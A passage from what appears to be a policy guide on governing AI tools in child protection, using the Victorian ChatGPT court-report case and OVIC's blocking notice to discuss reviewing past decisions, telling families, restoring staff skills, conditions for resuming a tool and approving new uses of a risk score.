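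The notice required the department to keep the blocks until 5 November 2026. In August 2026, OVIC's page on the investigation showed no amendment, and it is unclear whether the department kept the blocks after the end date. The notice sets no end date for the instruction to staff. Ending the blocks would not make the earlier conduct lawful. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) warns that putting personal information into public AI tools may still breach rules on disclosure, security and sending data outside the state.

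### Reviewing past decisions

Stopping a tool doesn't correct the decisions staff have already made with it. The Victorian department withdrew the court report, submitted a new one, and then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. Senior child protection staff looked for closed cases that needed further action, whether because of ChatGPT or poor practice in general.

Reviewers found signs of possible ChatGPT use, such as American spelling, unusually polished language and glowing descriptions of parents, in 100 cases. The documents included court reports, case plans and risk assessments. The figure is rough because reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from a worker. They thought none of the other documents could have affected the assessment of risk as seriously as the original report. OVIC agreed about the nine examples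 it saw.

The department called the original case an isolated incident. OVIC thought the examples suggested that staff had used ChatGPT for more documents, probably with personal information. Colleagues had also known for three or four months that the worker was using it. The reviewers could have settled much of this in an afternoon if they had had drafts and access logs.

For an approved tool with good records, a council can start its review with the decisions most likely to be wrong and hardest to undo. If staff drifted into following a risk score, it might first read the cases that workers closed after changing their judgement to match the score, then those where a child is still in care. The review should go back to the last audit that found practice sound, because the drift may have started long before anyone noticed it. The reviewers shouldn't see the score, and two of them should read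 any case where it's unclear whether the decision was right.

At an hour a case, reviewing 796 cases would take one person about 21 weeks. A council that can't spare the staff could review a random sample of the less urgent cases, and the rest of them only if it finds serious mistakes in the sample.

### Telling people and restoring skills

The Victorian department told the people affected by the court report that their information had gone to an outside company. The mother, father and carer variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed at the news. Such reactions are a reason to tell people carefully and give them somebody to ring, but they don't justify keeping the news from them. The investigation report doesn't record whether the department also told the families in the other cases reviewers had flagged.

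A letter should explain in plain words what the tool did, which decision it may have affected, whether someone is looking at that decision again, and how to challenge it. Letters should go first to people whose decisions could still change. If a family was told "a social worker decided" but the social worker had just accepted the tool's score, the letter should also correct that.

Staff may need practice before they can do the work well without the tool. Experienced workers could begin with closed cases and compare their conclusions, while anyone who joined after the tool was introduced could work beside a colleague for their first 20 reports. Caseloads will have to fall during this period. Blind reviews can show when the team is ready, so the council should run them before a planned withdrawal.

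### Conditions for return

OVIC allowed the Victorian department to ask for changes to the blocks before they ended. It accepted that language models might get better at understanding context, or the department might improve its own controls. But any application had to include evidence of the new controls, and for child protection OVIC wanted "the highest standards of verifiable evidence". The burden was on the department to show that restoring access was safe.

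The end date fits awkwardly with this. The blocking requirement could lapse on 5 November 2026 even if the department had produced no evidence at all. A regulator may have good legal reasons to limit an order to two years, but a council deciding about its own tool can make the return depend on conditions instead:

- The auditor has found the cause of the problem, and the service has changed it.
- Staff have passed a new planted-case test at their normal caseload.
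- The owner has signed an updated role statement, with a new baseline from the period without the tool.
- Urgent reviews of past decisions are complete.

Retraining everyone wouldn't meet these conditions if the cause was a rota that left five minutes for each file. One team could resume using the tool three months before the others, with planted cases every month. If the old pattern returns, the council will have lost less than if it had switched the tool back on everywhere.

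### Approving the new role

An unapproved use is sometimes a good idea. For example, a score for screening new reports might also help a team decide which open cases to close. A council that forbids every new use will miss improvements. It can openly approve the new role, but it should stop the use while it decides.

Approving the use takes the same work as approving a new tool. For closures, the council would write a separate role statement, check that the law and the supplier's contract permit the use, and ask families and staff what they think. Nobody who let the use begin should vote on it. If the proposal is to make the tool's answer the default, the council also needs the safeguards for families that any openly automated decision requires.

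It also needs evidence about the new task. The closures staff have already made with the score are a poor test because nobody set up a comparison. The council could take cases that staff closed before they had the score, calculate what the score would have been, and see how many children were reported again within a year. If 4% of low-scoring children and 12% of high-scoring children were reported again, the score may be useful for this purpose. If the figures were 7% and 8%, it would add little. Even a good result would leave out the cases staff kept open, so the next step should be a small trial with the score hidden from some workers.

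Even if the council approves the use for the future, it still has to review the earlier closures, because staff made them with a score that nobody had tested for that purpose. It should also count how often it approves a use that staff have already started. If it has approved six such uses in two years and refused none, staff will reasonably conclude that they can ignore the role statement.
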